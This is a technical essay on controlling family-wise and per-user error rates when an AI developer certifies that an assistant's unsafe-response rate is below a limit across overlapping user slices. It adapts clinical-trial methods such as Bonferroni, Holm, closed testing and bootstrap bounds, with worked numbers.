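This approach reduces statistical power, and the simplest test shows how large the loss can be. The 300-prompt test for under-18s is a *zero-failure test*, because a single unsafe response fails the slice. The 300 is a round number, and the minimum at the 5% level is 299. A slice exactly at the 1% limit would pass 4.954% of the time with 299 prompts and 5.004% of the time with 298. A stricter limit of 0.1% would require 2,995 prompts.

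Now suppose the model's true unsafe rate is 0.1% in every slice, a tenth of the limit. Each slice passes the 299-prompt test 74% of the time. If the developer writes separate prompts for each slice, all 20 slices pass with probability 0.74²⁰, or about 0.25%. The developer could almost never make the joint claim, even after running 5,980 prompts on a model this safe.

Larger tests that tolerate a few failures do much better. In each row below, a slice exactly at the 1% limit has at most a 5% chance of receiving a false assurance. The chance of passing is calculated for a true failure rate of 0.1% in every slice.

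| Prompts per slice | Unsafe responses allowed | Chance that one slice passes | Chance that all 20 pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 0.25% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% | 18% |
| 628 | 2 | 97% | 59% |
| 773 | 3 | 99% | 85% |

The developer has to choose a row before seeing any results. If it starts with 299 prompts, finds one unsafe response and then extends the test to 473, an unsafe slice has two chances to pass, so its probability of passing can exceed 5%.

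Sharing prompts between slices also helps. Every user belongs to five slices, so one prompt from a Spanish-speaking teenager can count toward both the Spanish and under-18 results. If users divided evenly among the four levels of each attribute, a common pool of 1,196 prompts could supply 299 to every slice. At a true unsafe-response rate of 0.1%, there is a 30% chance that the whole pool would produce no unsafe responses, in which case all 20 slices would pass. Compared with using separate prompts for each slice, sharing takes a fifth as many prompts and makes passing more than 100 times as likely. The joint claim stays valid because it doesn't require independent tests.

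With 299 separate prompts per slice and a true rate of 0.1% everywhere, about 15 of the 20 slices pass on average. The developer can't make the joint claim, but it will probably want to publish the results that passed. Doing so turns the joint claim into a list of separate claims. The argument for skipping the correction then no longer applies, because it assumed the developer would claim nothing unless every slice passed. A developer that publishes whatever passes again has a 64% chance of giving at least one false assurance when all 20 slices are at the limit.

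## Keeping the chance of any false claim small

A developer that wants to publish a separate verdict for each slice can keep the family-wise error rate at 5% by making every test stricter. Several methods do this, and some let the developer certify more of the slices that really are safe.

### Strong control

Write r₁ to r₂₀ for the true unsafe rates in the 20 slices. With a 1% limit, the family-wise error rate is:

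FWER(r₁, …, r₂₀) = P(the developer certifies at least one slice i with rᵢ ≥ 1%)

This probability depends on the true rates, which the developer does not know. A procedure has *strong control* at the 5% level if the FWER is at most 5% for every possible combination of rates. Luschei and Brannath (2026), in *Family‐Wise Error Rate Control in Clinical Trials With Overlapping Populations*, define strong control the same way for treatments. *Weak control* guarantees this limit only when every slice is unsafe.

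Weak control is not enough for safety claims. Suppose a developer first checks whether any of 20 slices has a p-value of 0.25% or less and, if one does, certifies every slice with a p-value below 5%. If all 20 are at the limit, the first check succeeds at most 5% of the time, so the FWER is at most 5%. But if one slice is extremely safe, the first check almost always succeeds. If the other 19 are at the limit and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false assurance is 62%.

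### Four corrections for the same four p-values

An earlier draft of the FDA guidance applies several corrections to the p-values 0.012, 0.026, 0.016 and 0.055. If these came from tests of under-18s, Spanish, medical questions and the phone app, in that order, the first three slices would pass at the 5% level without a correction.

The *Bonferroni* method, the simple correction used earlier, divides the 5% by the number of claims. With four claims the cut-off is 0.0125, and only the claim about under-18s passes. The chance of at least one false assurance is at most the sum of the separate chances, so four chances of at most 1.25% each keep it to 5% or less, however the tests depend on each other.

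The developer can also divide the 5% unequally, as long as it does so in advance. Drug companies may give a larger share to outcomes that matter more clinically. Giving the most important slices a larger share would often be a mistake for safety claims, because a larger share makes it more likely that a slice is falsely certified as safe. The slices where a false assurance would do the most harm should get smaller shares.

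The *Holm* procedure starts with the same cut-off but relaxes it after each success:

1. Compare the smallest p-value, 0.012, with 5% divided by four, or 0.0125. Under-18s pass.
2. Compare the next, 0.016, with 5% divided by three, or 0.0167. Medical questions pass.
3. Compare the next, 0.026, with 5% divided by two, or 0.025. Spanish fails, and the procedure stops without testing the phone app.

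Holm still has strong control despite the extra certificate. Suppose two of the four slices are unsafe. Before Holm first certifies one of them, it can have certified at most the two safe slices, so the cut-off at that point is at most 2.5%. The chance that at least one of the unsafe slices has a p-value that low is at most 5%. The same reasoning works for any number of unsafe slices.

*Closed testing* includes Holm as a special case. For every combination of slices (15 combinations for four slices), the developer tests the hypothesis that all the slices in it are unsafe. The developer can certify a slice only by rejecting this hypothesis, at the 5% level, for every combination that includes the slice. If Spanish and the phone app are the unsafe slices, the developer can't certify either without rejecting the hypothesis that both are unsafe. That hypothesis is true, so the chance of rejecting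 it is at most 5%.

The developer may use any valid test for each combination. If it uses Bonferroni for all of them, the result is the same as Holm's. Spanish belongs to eight combinations and passes in seven. It fails only when paired with the phone app, because the smaller of the pair's two p-values is 0.026, just above the cut-off of 0.025. A slightly more powerful test for that pair would be enough to certify Spanish.

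With a *fixed testing order*, the developer lists the slices in advance, tests each at the full 5% level instead of dividing the 5% among them, and stops at the first failure. It can issue a false assurance only if it certifies the first unsafe slice on its list, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The table below assumes the developer chose the order under-18s, medical questions, Spanish, phone app.

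| Slice | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-18s | 0.012 | Pass (cut-off 0.0125) | Pass (0.0125) | Pass (0.05) |
| Medical questions | 0.016 | Fail (0.0125) | Pass (0.0167) | Pass (0.05) |
| Spanish | 0.026 | Fail (0.0125) | Fail (0.025) | Pass (0.05) |
| Phone app | 0.055 | Fail (0.0125) | Not tested | Fail (0.05) |

The fixed order does best here, but only because the phone app comes last. If it came first, the developer could not certify anything. The final FDA guidance gives the example of a first test with a p-value of 0.59 and a second with 0.001. The second result is strong evidence, but it doesn't count because the first test failed. The developer must choose its method, limit and sample size before seeing any results.

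If tests are only partly ordered, the chance of a false claim can exceed the intended 5%. *Gatekeeping Procedures in Clinical Trials* (Dmitrienko and Tamhane) describes a trial with two main outcomes and a secondary one. A flawed plan tests each main outcome at 2.5% and, if either succeeds, tests the secondary outcome at 5%. If the drug has a large effect on one main outcome and none on anything else, the secondary test almost always goes ahead. The other main outcome then has a 2.5% chance of a false positive and the secondary outcome has a 5% chance, so the chance of at least one is about 7.4% if the tests are independent. A developer would make the same mistake by testing under-18s and medical questions at 2.5% each, then testing Spanish at 5% if either passed.

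### The price for twenty slices

For 20 independent tests, the developer needs a level *a* for each claim such that (1 − *a*)²⁰ = 0.95, which gives about 0.26%, slightly more lenient than Bonferroni's 0.25%. According to the FDA, this product rule is also valid when the tests are positively correlated, but it can fail when they are negatively correlated.

The zero-failure test described earlier needed 299 prompts per slice at the 5% level. At the 0.26% level it needs 594, because 0.99 to the power 594 is just under 0.26%. Bonferroni would need 597. The correction makes the tests 20 times stricter but only doubles the number of prompts, because each additional safe response multiplies the p-value by 0.99. With separate prompts for each slice, the total rises from 5,980 to 11,880.

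The developer also certifies fewer safe slices. The next table compares the earlier uncorrected tests with corrected ones, again assuming a true unsafe rate of 0.1% in every slice.

| Unsafe responses allowed | Prompts per slice, no correction | Chance that a slice passes | Prompts per slice, FWER at 5% | Chance that a slice passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 594 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 815 | 80% |
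| 2 | 628 | 97% | 1,006 | 92% |

With 594 prompts per slice, the developer would certify about 11 of the 20 slices on average. To certify each safe slice 92% of the time, it needs 1,006 prompts instead of 473.

Holm barely improves on this when the tests allow no unsafe responses. With 597 prompts, a slice with one unsafe response has a p-value of 1.7%, so Holm would certify it only after 18 other slices had passed. Testing in a fixed order does even worse with small tests. If the developer uses 299 prompts per slice and stops at the first slice that fails, it certifies only about three slices on average. With 628 prompts and two unsafe responses allowed, it certifies about 15, so a fixed order is reasonable only if each slice is very likely to pass.

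### Using the overlap between slices

Bonferroni allows for the worst possible dependence between tests, so it is stricter than necessary when errors tend to occur together. The draft FDA guidance estimates that if several outcomes have correlations of 0.6 to 0.8, a Bonferroni correction intended to hold the FWER at 5% results in an FWER of about 4% to 3%. The FDA generally doesn't let companies relax the correction for this reason, because the true correlation between two medical outcomes is hard to know.

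Overlapping slices are easier, because the developer can count the prompts they share. Brannath and colleagues derive the correlation for one treatment tested in two overlapping populations of equal size. If π is the share of all patients who are in the overlap, the correlation between the two test statistics is:

2π / (1 + π)

With 20% of patients in the overlap, the correlation is one third. It is zero if the populations are separate and one if they are identical. For populations of different sizes, Luschei and Brannath's general formula reduces to n₁₂ / √(n₁n₂) if half the patients in each stratum get the treatment, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of patients in the two populations and n₁₂ is the number in both. The same formula works for an AI test if the slices draw on a common pool of prompts and the unsafe rate is the same throughout.

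A *maximum-statistic* method uses these correlations to calculate a critical value. It assumes that every slice is at the limit and calculates how the largest test statistic would vary between samples. The critical value is the number that this largest statistic would exceed 5% of the time. Even one slice at the limit is therefore unlikely to exceed the critical value, which keeps the chance of any false assurance small.

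Accounting for the correlation between slices often helps only modestly. For two slices with a correlation of one third, the significance level for each test rises from 2.5% under Bonferroni to about 2.65%. In the 20-slice example, if users divide evenly among the levels, two slices from different rows share a quarter of their users, so their correlation is 0.25. A common pool would need 2,376 prompts to supply 594 to each slice, and relaxing the critical value to account for this correlation would save only about six prompts per slice.

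A small gain can still change a verdict. Closed testing failed to certify Spanish because it could not reject the hypothesis for Spanish paired with the phone app, where the smaller p-value was 0.026. If the two test statistics are roughly normal and have a correlation of 0.25, the chance of a p-value that small in at least one of the two slices is 4.99%. That is just low enough to reject the hypothesis for the pair, so Spanish passes.

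When no simple formula is available, the developer can estimate the correlations from the test data. Vogel, Schaarschmidt and colleagues (2020) describe a way to do this in *Model-based simultaneous inference for multiple subgroups and multiple endpoints*. They fit a separate statistical model to each subgroup, then combine the contributions of individual patients to estimate how the results are correlated. Their method handles yes-or-no outcomes and overlapping subgroups. It is always less strict than Bonferroni, and this advantage grows with the correlation.

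### Bounds for every slice at once

Cherian and Candès also use the bootstrap, the resampling method mentioned earlier, to find a bound for every group such that, in large samples, all the bounds are correct together with a chosen probability. A safety claim needs upper bounds on the unsafe rate. Their algorithm then works like this:

1. For each slice, record its observed unsafe rate and its share of the sample.
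2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, so that some responses appear more than once and others not at all.
3. For each slice, calculate how far the unsafe rate in the new sample falls below the observed rate. Multiply this shortfall by the slice's share of the original sample and its share of the new sample, then divide by a scale factor, s.
4. Keep only the largest result across all slices.
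5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several hundred times, and let t be the value that 95% of the largest results do not exceed.
6. Set each slice's upper bound to its observed rate plus t × s / share², using its share of the original sample.

The developer can certify every slice whose upper bound is below 1%. The method accounts for overlap between slices because step 4 compares them all within the same resample.

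Step 3 multiplies by the slice's share because the unsafe rate in a very small slice, such as one with only five responses, varies widely between resamples. Without the multiplication, the smallest slices would determine t for everyone. But multiplying by the shares alone makes the bounds for small and even medium-sized groups too wide to be useful. The scale factor corrects this. In the version that Cherian and Candès recommend, it is the standard deviation of all the outcomes multiplied by the slice's share to the power 1.5. For any slice below a chosen minimum share, such as 1% of the sample, the formula uses the minimum instead.

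Above the minimum share, the margin shrinks with the square root of the slice's size, as in an ordinary confidence interval. Below it, the margin widens much faster, which protects the guarantee by making tiny groups very hard to certify. A slice with half the minimum share has a margin four times as wide as a slice at the minimum, while ordinary sampling error alone would make it only 1.4 times as wide.

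Cherian and Candès demonstrate the method on a model that predicts a range of values meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. The model's input is a number between 0 and 5. To check whether the 90% also held within parts of that scale, they took every interval that starts and ends at a multiple of 0.1. There are 1,275 of these, and many overlap almost completely. From 4,000 data points, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the predicted range contained the true value at least 80.2% of the time in every interval of length 1 and at least 83.0% of the time in every interval of length 2. A Bonferroni correction would have required testing each interval at a level of 0.004%.

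The guarantee is weaker in small samples. In simulations with a target error rate of 10%, at least one of the recommended bounds was wrong in 13% to 19% of trials with 100 to 400 data points, and in 9% to 12% of trials with 1,600. The problem is worse when failures are rare. If the sample contains no unsafe responses, every resample also contains none, so the bootstrap estimates zero uncertainty, even with ten prompts. This is another reason to prefer exact binomial tests near a 1% limit.

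### When slices share the same prompts

In a clinical trial, results from two populations are correlated because some patients belong to both. AI tests have another source of correlation. A developer can send the same set of prompts as a 15-year-old, a Hindi speaker and a retiree, changing only the persona. A prompt that gets an unsafe response for one persona will probably do so for others. The results for Hindi and Spanish speakers can then be strongly correlated even if no user belongs to both slices, in which case the overlap formula would give a correlation of zero.

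Cherian and Candès assume that the rows of data are independent draws, but 20 responses to the same prompt are not independent. The developer should therefore resample whole prompts, keeping all the responses to each one together. Resampling individual responses loses the correlation between slices and may set the critical value too high.

Repeating a prompt within a slice is more dangerous. Suppose the under-18 test sends each of 60 prompts with five teenage personas, giving 300 responses. In the extreme case where the persona makes no difference, these amount to only 60 independent responses. A slice with a failure rate exactly at the 1% limit then passes the zero-failure test 55% of the time instead of 5%. Bonferroni can't fix this, because it assumes that each separate test is valid. The 594 prompts in the 20-slice example must also be independent, not variations on a few prompts.

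### When differences within a slice cancel out

A slice can also be at its limit because one part is above it and another is below it. If 20% of under-18s are younger teenagers with an unsafe rate of 3%, and the rest have a rate of 0.5%, the average is exactly 1%. Luschei and Brannath show that the usual way of controlling the FWER can fail in this case.

In their example, three strata contain one sixth, one sixth and two thirds of patients. The drug has no effect in the first stratum, improves the outcome by 4 points in the second and worsens it by 1 point in the third. The trial tests the drug in all patients and also in the second and third strata combined. The average effect is zero in both populations, so any claim of benefit is false. The nominal FWER was 2.5%, but the true rate was 18% to 19%.

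The cause is chance variation in who enters the trial. A sample of 600 should contain about 100 patients from the second stratum and 400 from the third, in which case the gains and losses cancel out. If it contains 110 and 390 instead, the test statistic for the whole population rises by about two standard errors, which is almost enough for a false success. The standard analysis treats the number of patients in each stratum as fixed, so its standard error omits this variation. Larger trials don't solve the problem, because the imbalance shrinks no faster than the standard error.

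The example is extreme because the 4-point benefit is eight times the standard deviation of outcomes within a stratum. Luschei and Brannath also simulated a wider range of trials with 500 patients and compared several remedies. In the table, the target is 2.5%, and power is the average share of real effects that each method detected.

| Method | FWER, no differences between strata | FWER, moderate differences | FWER, extreme differences | Power, moderate differences |
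|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard analysis | 2.6% | 6.5% | 31.5% | 89% |
| Standard analysis with bootstrap | 2.6% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 89% |
| Marginal tests | 2.5% | 1.6% | 0.3% | 87% |
| Marginal tests with bootstrap | 2.7% | 3.0% | 3.9% | 88% |
| Stratified estimate with bootstrap | 2.7% | 3.0% | 3.9% | 88% |
| Random-effects model | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 6% |

The bootstrap versions redraw the number of patients in each stratum, so the critical value reflects the variation that the standard analysis omits. Marginal tests add the differences between strata directly to the standard error. The stratified estimate measures the effect within each stratum, then weights the results by stratum size. The random-effects model treats the strata's effects as random draws from a normal distribution, which fits this problem badly. Luschei and Brannath also tried shrinking the strata's averages toward each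 other before running the marginal tests, but this made almost no difference.

They prefer the standard analysis with the bootstrap. Its error rate still slightly exceeds the target, though under extreme differences it falls to 2.8% with 1,000 patients. Marginal tests without the bootstrap stayed below the target in these simulations, but their power fell from 87% to 3% when outcomes in the control group also varied greatly between strata.

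The zero-failure test avoids the problem if the developer draws its prompts at random from everything the slice's users send. Each response then has a 1% chance of being unsafe, averaged over younger and older teenagers, so the 4.9% error rate for 300 prompts still holds. The error rate can be higher if the test set has the wrong mix of users. For example, if younger teenagers supply only 10% of the prompts instead of 20%, the slice passes about 10% of the time.

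Even a valid test of the average provides little evidence about younger teenagers, whose unsafe rate is three times the limit. The developer could test them as a separate slice. Luschei and Brannath warn against testing every stratum separately in a trial, because this adds many hypotheses and leaves few patients for each. The added hypotheses are a minor problem for an AI developer, since a 21st slice raises the requirement from 594 prompts per slice to 599. Finding 599 realistic prompts from younger teenagers is harder.

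## Keeping the chance for a random user small

A developer can control the per-user error rate instead, by correcting only for claims that apply to the same person. It can then use smaller tests, but it usually needs to know how its users are spread across the slices. It also accepts a higher chance that its report contains a false assurance for somebody.

### The formula

Brannath and colleagues give this formula for the per-user error rate:

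```
Per-user error rate = Σ π(J) × P(false assurance for at least one slice in J)
```

Here J is a set of slices, π(J) is the prevalence of the stratum whose users belong to exactly those slices, and the probability is the error rate in that stratum. Σ adds the results for all strata, so two overlapping slices give a sum of three terms.

The per-user rate can never exceed the family-wise rate. A false assurance for any slice in J is also a false assurance somewhere in the report, so no stratum's error rate can be higher than the family-wise rate. The per-user rate is the average of the strata's error rates, weighted by prevalence, so it can't be higher either. Any procedure that keeps the family-wise rate at 5% therefore keeps the per-user rate at or below 5%, and usually well below it. Per-user control uses that margin to relax the tests.

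Strong control of the per-user rate means keeping it at 5% or less for every combination of true unsafe rates. Luschei and Brannath (2025), in *The effect of estimating prevalences on the population-wise error rate*, prove that for many standard tests the rate is highest when every null hypothesis is only just true. For safety claims, that is when every slice is exactly at its limit. The proof doesn't cover slices whose parts differ and cancel out. They warn that the usual critical value can then be too lenient, as with the family-wise rate, and the bootstrap is again a remedy.

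### From separate slices to identical ones

The overlap between slices determines how much correction the per-user rate needs. Suppose a developer tests two slices on separate prompts, each at level *a*, and both slices are at their limits. A user in only one slice has a chance *a* of a false assurance, and a user in both has a chance 2*a* − *a*². If a share π of covered users is in both slices, the per-user rate is *a* + π(*a* − *a*²). Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *a* gives the following levels.

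| Share of users in both slices | Level for each claim | Prompts per slice, no unsafe responses allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (separate slices) | 5.00% | 299 |
| 20% | 4.20% | 316 |
| 40% | 3.61% | 331 |
| 100% (identical slices) | 2.53% | 366 |

The correction needed ranges from none when slices share no users to the full family-wise correction when they are identical. Family-wise control with separate prompts for each slice would take 366 prompts per slice, regardless of overlap.

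Overlap exposes more users to two possible errors, but if the slices share prompts, it also makes the two errors more likely to happen together. Brannath and colleagues compare these effects to opposing forces. The per-user correction is largest at some intermediate amount of overlap, because nobody faces two errors when the slices don't overlap, and the two tests are the same test when they overlap completely.

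As with the family-wise rate, accounting for shared data often allows only a slightly less strict level for each claim. Luschei and Brannath consider a trial with a 2.5% target in which a third of patients belong only to the first population, a third only to the second, and a third to both. The correlation between the tests is 0.5 and the critical value is 2.06, so each claim is tested at a level of 1.97%, compared with 1.88% if the tests were independent.

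### Finding one critical value

With more than two slices, the developer finds the critical value by trial and error. It normally uses the same value for every slice, because controlling only the average would let a strict test for one slice offset a lenient test for another.

The earlier example with four p-values (under-18s, medical questions, Spanish and the phone app) can illustrate the search. Suppose each slice contains a quarter of all users, and belonging to one makes a user no more or less likely to belong to another. About 32% of users then belong to none of the four, so no claim covers them. Of the rest, 62% depend on one claim, 31% on two, 7% on three and fewer than 1% on all four. If the tests are independent, the search goes like this:

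1. Try a level of 4% per claim. The stratum error rates are 4.0%, 7.8%, 11.5% and 15.1% for users who depend on one, two, three and four claims.
2. Weight these by the shares of users. The average is 5.8%, which is too high.
3. Try 3%. The average is 4.3%, so the tests could be more lenient.
4. Keep narrowing the gap. At 3.46% per claim, the average is 5.0%.

If the tests are correlated, the developer calculates the stratum error rates from the joint distribution of the test statistics or by simulation, but the search stays the same.

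A developer can also report an *adjusted p-value* for each slice, which is the per-user error rate that would result from setting the cut-off at that slice's p-value. A slice passes if its adjusted p-value is at or below 5%. The Bonferroni version multiplies each p-value by the number of claims.

| Slice | Original p-value | Adjusted for the per-user rate | Adjusted by Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
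| Under-18s | 1.2% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Medical questions | 1.6% | 2.3% | 6.4% |
| Spanish | 2.6% | 3.8% | 10.4% |
| Phone app | 5.5% | 7.9% | 22.0% |

Per-user control certifies three slices, while Bonferroni certifies one and Holm certifies two. Testing in a fixed order also certifies three, but it requires the developer to rank the slices in advance.

The same critical value gives upper confidence bounds on the unsafe rates. If a slice has no unsafe responses in 300 prompts, its upper bound is 0.99% without correction, 1.11% with per-user control and 1.45% with Bonferroni. For a randomly chosen covered user, there is at least a 95% chance that the per-user bounds for all of that user's slices are correct. Bounds for other slices may be wrong more often.

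Per-user control cannot relax its cut-off after each success the way Holm does. Holm's extra leniency does not raise the family-wise rate, because a report already counts as a failure after its first false assurance. A second false assurance can still raise the per-user rate, because it can reach different people.

When the two slices, medical questions and under-18s, have a 20% overlap, each claim is tested at a level of 4.20%. If the developer relaxes the test for either slice to 5% once the other has passed, and both slices are at their limits, the per-user rate rises from 5% to 5.03%. This small increase breaks the guarantee, so the developer would have to start from a stricter cut-off. Brannath and colleagues leave such procedures to future research. They also defend the single critical value because it comes with simple confidence bounds, whereas the bounds that match a stepwise method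 often give no information beyond the pass or fail verdict.

### How much data it saves

Brannath and colleagues measure the savings by the sample size a trial needs for 80% power in each population. For standard tests, this size is proportional to (0.84 + *c*)², where *c* is the critical value. At their 2.5% target, *c* is 1.96 without correction.

Their simplest case has two equally large populations and a separate sample for each. If 40% of patients belong to both populations, per-user control raises *c* to about 2.10. The trial then needs about 10% more patients than it would without correction, because (2.94 / 2.80)² is about 1.10. Family-wise control raises *c* to 2.24 and requires 21% more patients than no correction. Per-user control therefore adds about half as many patients as family-wise control, and it would add even fewer if the overlap were smaller.

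Their next example tests two different drugs against a shared control group. Of the patients, 40% qualify only for the first drug, 40% only for the second and 20% for both. The trial divides the patients in the overlap equally between the two drugs and the control, so the two comparisons share only control patients. The formula for the correlation is:

```
(3/2)π / (1 + 2π) = 0.3 / 1.4 = 0.21
```

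The published article and its earlier version, *A liberal type I error rate for studies in precision medicine* (Brannath, Hillner and Rohmeyer, 2020), both give this correlation as 0.01. This appears to be a misprint, because a correlation of 0.21 reproduces the critical values they report, 2.23 for the family-wise rate and 2.03 for the per-user rate. Those values increase the required sample size by about 20% and 5%, respectively.

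The advantage is similar with three populations. Luschei and Brannath simulated 10,000 trials of a single treatment with randomly chosen overlaps. On average, per-user control needed 11% more patients than no correction, and family-wise control needed 29% more. The increase for per-user control ranged from almost nothing to 18%, depending on the overlaps.

Brannath and colleagues also simulated *umbrella trials*, which test several treatments on patients who have the same disease but different biomarkers. They divided 1,056 patients into four equal strata, each with its own treatment. Using Sun and colleagues' method, they tested all 15 combinations of strata and selected the one with the strongest result, if it passed the critical value. The combinations overlap, since each patient belongs to eight of them.

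| True effects | Control | Power | Selected patients who do not benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in all four strata | Per-user | 36.2% | 0% |
| | Family-wise | 27.4% | 0% |
| In one stratum only | Per-user | 81.5% | 11.5% |
| | Family-wise | 75.1% | 10.2% |
| None | Per-user | – | 4.2% |
| | Family-wise | – | 2.4% |

The last column averages over all simulated trials, counting trials that select nobody as zero. When no treatment works, every selection is wrong, so the column shows the family-wise rate. In that case, per-user control at 2.5% raised the chance of a false finding from 2.4% to 4.2%. But when all the treatments worked equally well, it also raised the chance of finding an effect by about a third.

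The middle rows show a weakness of both error rates. When only one treatment worked, more than 10% of the selected patients did not benefit, whichever rate the trial controlled. Each claim is about the average effect in a combination of strata, so a strong effect in one stratum can raise the average enough to support the claim even if another stratum has no effect. Similarly, in the under-18 slice, good results for older teenagers can hide poor results for younger ones.

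### The assistant with twenty slices

Each user of the 20-slice assistant belongs to five slices. If all 20 slices are at their limits and the tests are independent, the per-user rate is 1 − (1 − *a*)⁵. This rate is 5% when *a* is about 1.02%, and a zero-failure test at that level needs 457 prompts per slice. The table compares this with the earlier results. The percentages in the table are the chances that a slice passes if its true unsafe rate is 0.1%.

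| Unsafe responses allowed | No correction | Per-user rate at 5% | Family-wise rate at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 prompts (74%) | 457 prompts (63%) | 594 prompts (55%) |
| 1 | 473 prompts (92%) | 659 prompts (86%) | 815 prompts (80%) |
| 2 | 628 prompts (97%) | 835 prompts (95%) | 1,006 prompts (92%) |

With zero-failure tests, the total is 9,140 prompts, compared with 5,980 without correction and 11,880 for family-wise control. The developer would certify about 13 of the 20 slices on average, compared with 11 under family-wise control.

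The drawback is an 18.5% chance that the report contains at least one false assurance if every slice is at its limit (1 − 0.9898²⁰). This is well below the 64% without correction, but a developer that tests this way shouldn't claim 95% confidence that all its certificates are correct.

In this example, the 5% bound holds for each user, not just on average. Every user depends on exactly five independent tests, so each user's risk is 5% when all the slices are at their limits. If some slices are safe, the risks differ between users, but none exceeds 5%. The calculation also doesn't depend on the prevalences, so the developer could set its critical value without usage data.

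Adding slices widens the gap between the two rates. Suppose the developer replaces the four language slices with 100, one for each language, for a total of 116 slices. Each user still belongs to five slices, so per-user control still takes 457 prompts per slice, while family-wise control would take 769. If the developer stays with 457 and every slice is at its limit, the chance of at least one false assurance across all slices rises to 70%, while each user's risk stays at 5%.

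A developer that finds this too lenient can lower its per-user target. For the original 20 slices, a per-user target of about 1.3% would require the same 594 prompts as a family-wise target of 5%. Brannath and colleagues suggest setting the per-user target at the customary family-wise level, which is 2.5% in drug trials, but concede that this choice is equally arbitrary for both rates.

### Where the weights come from

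When some users depend on more claims than others, the developer does need to know the prevalences. A drug trial can often estimate them from the patients who enroll. An AI developer can't use its test set this way, because it decides how many prompts to write for each slice. The 20-slice test has 457 prompts for Hindi and 457 for English, however many people use each language. Usage logs are a better source. Brannath and colleagues similarly advise taking the prevalences from a more representative study when a trial's patients are unrepresentative.

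The developer then has to decide whether to count messages or users, and over what period. According to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), just over 5% of ChatGPT messages are about healthcare, but one in four of its more than 800 million regular users asks about it each week. More than 40 million people, or about 5% of regular users, do so on any given day. The medical slice could therefore have a weight of 5% or 25%. If it is the only slice at its limit and the developer tests at the 1.02% level, the chance of a false assurance is about 0.05% for a random message and 0.25% for a random weekly user.

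The per-user rate counts people, so the 25% is closer to what the developer needs. A longer period would probably give an even higher share, since some people ask about their health only a few times a year. A sensible period is however long the claim will be in use. One drawback of counting people is that someone who asks one medical question gets the same weight as someone who asks every day.

The 20-slice example assigns each user a single main use, but a student may do schoolwork on Monday and ask about a rash on Tuesday. That student depends on six claims and, at the 1.02% level, has a risk of 6.0%. A person with all four types of use depends on eight claims and has a risk of 7.9%. If half of all users had two uses and the rest had one, the per-user rate would be about 5.5%. The developer could bring it back to 5% with 466 prompts per slice, only nine more than before, so it can assume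 more overlap than it sees without adding many prompts.

Age is harder because the developer often has to infer it. Suppose an age predictor correctly labels 80% of under-18s but also labels 5% of adults as under 18. If it labels 12.5% of all users as under 18, the true share of under-18s is (12.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or 10%. More than a third of the users labeled under 18 are adults, and 2% of all users are under-18s whom the system treats as adults. A claim tested with protections for minors switched on doesn't apply to these misclassified under-18s, so they need a separate claim tested on the version they get.

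A developer that knows only the size of each slice can multiply the shares to estimate the overlaps, provided the attributes are unrelated. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports that adults under 50 and college graduates were among the groups more likely to use chatbots for health in a June 2026 survey of US adults. Overall chatbot use followed a similar pattern, so age and education may be less strongly linked to health use among people who already use chatbots. The developer can check this by counting the overlaps in its logs.

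### When the weights are estimates

Random error in the weights has little effect on the per-user error rate. Luschei and Brannath simulated trials with two to eight overlapping populations, which form up to 255 strata. In each trial, they estimated the prevalences from 500 patients, used those estimates to set the critical value, and calculated the true per-user rate. With a 2.5% target, the true rate averaged 2.50% for every number of populations. It fell outside the range from 2.375% to 2.625% in about 5% of the simulated trials. With three populations, 100 patients were enough to keep every result within 15% of the target.

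The per-user rate is this stable because a wrong prevalence only shifts weight from one stratum to another, and the strata's error rates usually differ by just a few percentage points. The exception is a small stratum that doesn't appear in the sample. Its weight is zero, so its users' risk doesn't affect the critical value. Luschei and Brannath suggest giving every such stratum a minimum weight, for example half of what it would have if all strata were equally large. This makes the tests stricter. In simulations with six populations and at least one unsampled stratum, it lowered the true per-user rate from 2.5% to 1.4%.

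A developer can also calculate how far its own rate may be from the target. Luschei and Brannath (2026), in *A prediction interval for the population-wise error rate*, derive a 95% interval for the true rate. With a 5% target, it is:

```
5% ± 1.96 × γ / √N
```

N is the number of people in the sample used to estimate the prevalences, and γ is the standard deviation of the stratum error rates across users. If everyone has the same risk, as in the 20-slice example, γ is zero and errors in the prevalences have no effect. For the two slices with a 20% overlap, the stratum error rates are 4.2% and 8.2%, and γ is 1.6 percentage points. A sample of 1,000 users from the logs would give an interval from 4.9% to 5.1%.

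In simulations with strata of equal size, these intervals contained the true rate between 94.5% and 95.4% of the time. They were less reliable when a stratum was very small. With two populations, 500 patients and randomly chosen prevalences, coverage averaged 87% and was only 6% in one case. Larger samples help, and an AI developer with millions of users can easily draw them.

The interval covers only the error from drawing a random sample. It doesn't cover errors from logs that span too short a period or from an age predictor that misses teenagers, which can be much larger. Suppose one week of logs puts 20% of users in both slices, but the true figure over a year is 40%. The per-user rate is then 5.8%, well outside the interval from 4.9% to 5.1%, and a bigger sample from the same week would not reveal the problem.

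## Which users bear the errors that an average allows

A developer can hold the average per-user error rate at 5% and still leave some users with a risk several times as high, even if its usage data are perfect. The users most at risk are in small strata to which many claims apply. Each additional claim is another chance of a false assurance, and these users are too few to raise the average much.

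### Two limits on a stratum's risk

Controlling the average does put some limit on the risk in each stratum. Brannath and colleagues give two upper bounds for a stratum J, where α is the per-user target and |J| is the number of slices its users belong to:

```
Prevalence bound:    stratum error rate ≤ α / π(J)
Claim-count bound:   stratum error rate ≤ |J| × α
```

The prevalence bound holds because the average error rate is the sum of each stratum's prevalence times its error rate. No term in that sum is negative, so none can exceed the total of 5%. A stratum with half of all users can therefore have an error rate of at most 10%, and a stratum with a fifth of them at most 25%. For a stratum with 5% of users or fewer, the bound is 100% or more, so it doesn't limit the error rate.

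The claim-count bound holds only if the developer tests every slice at the same level. Every covered user depends on at least one claim, so when all slices are at their limits, no stratum has an error rate below the level of a single test. If that level were above 5%, the average error rate would be too. A user who depends on five claims therefore has an error rate of at most 25%, which is five times 5%. If the tests are independent, the rate is at most 23%, and shared prompts usually lower it further.

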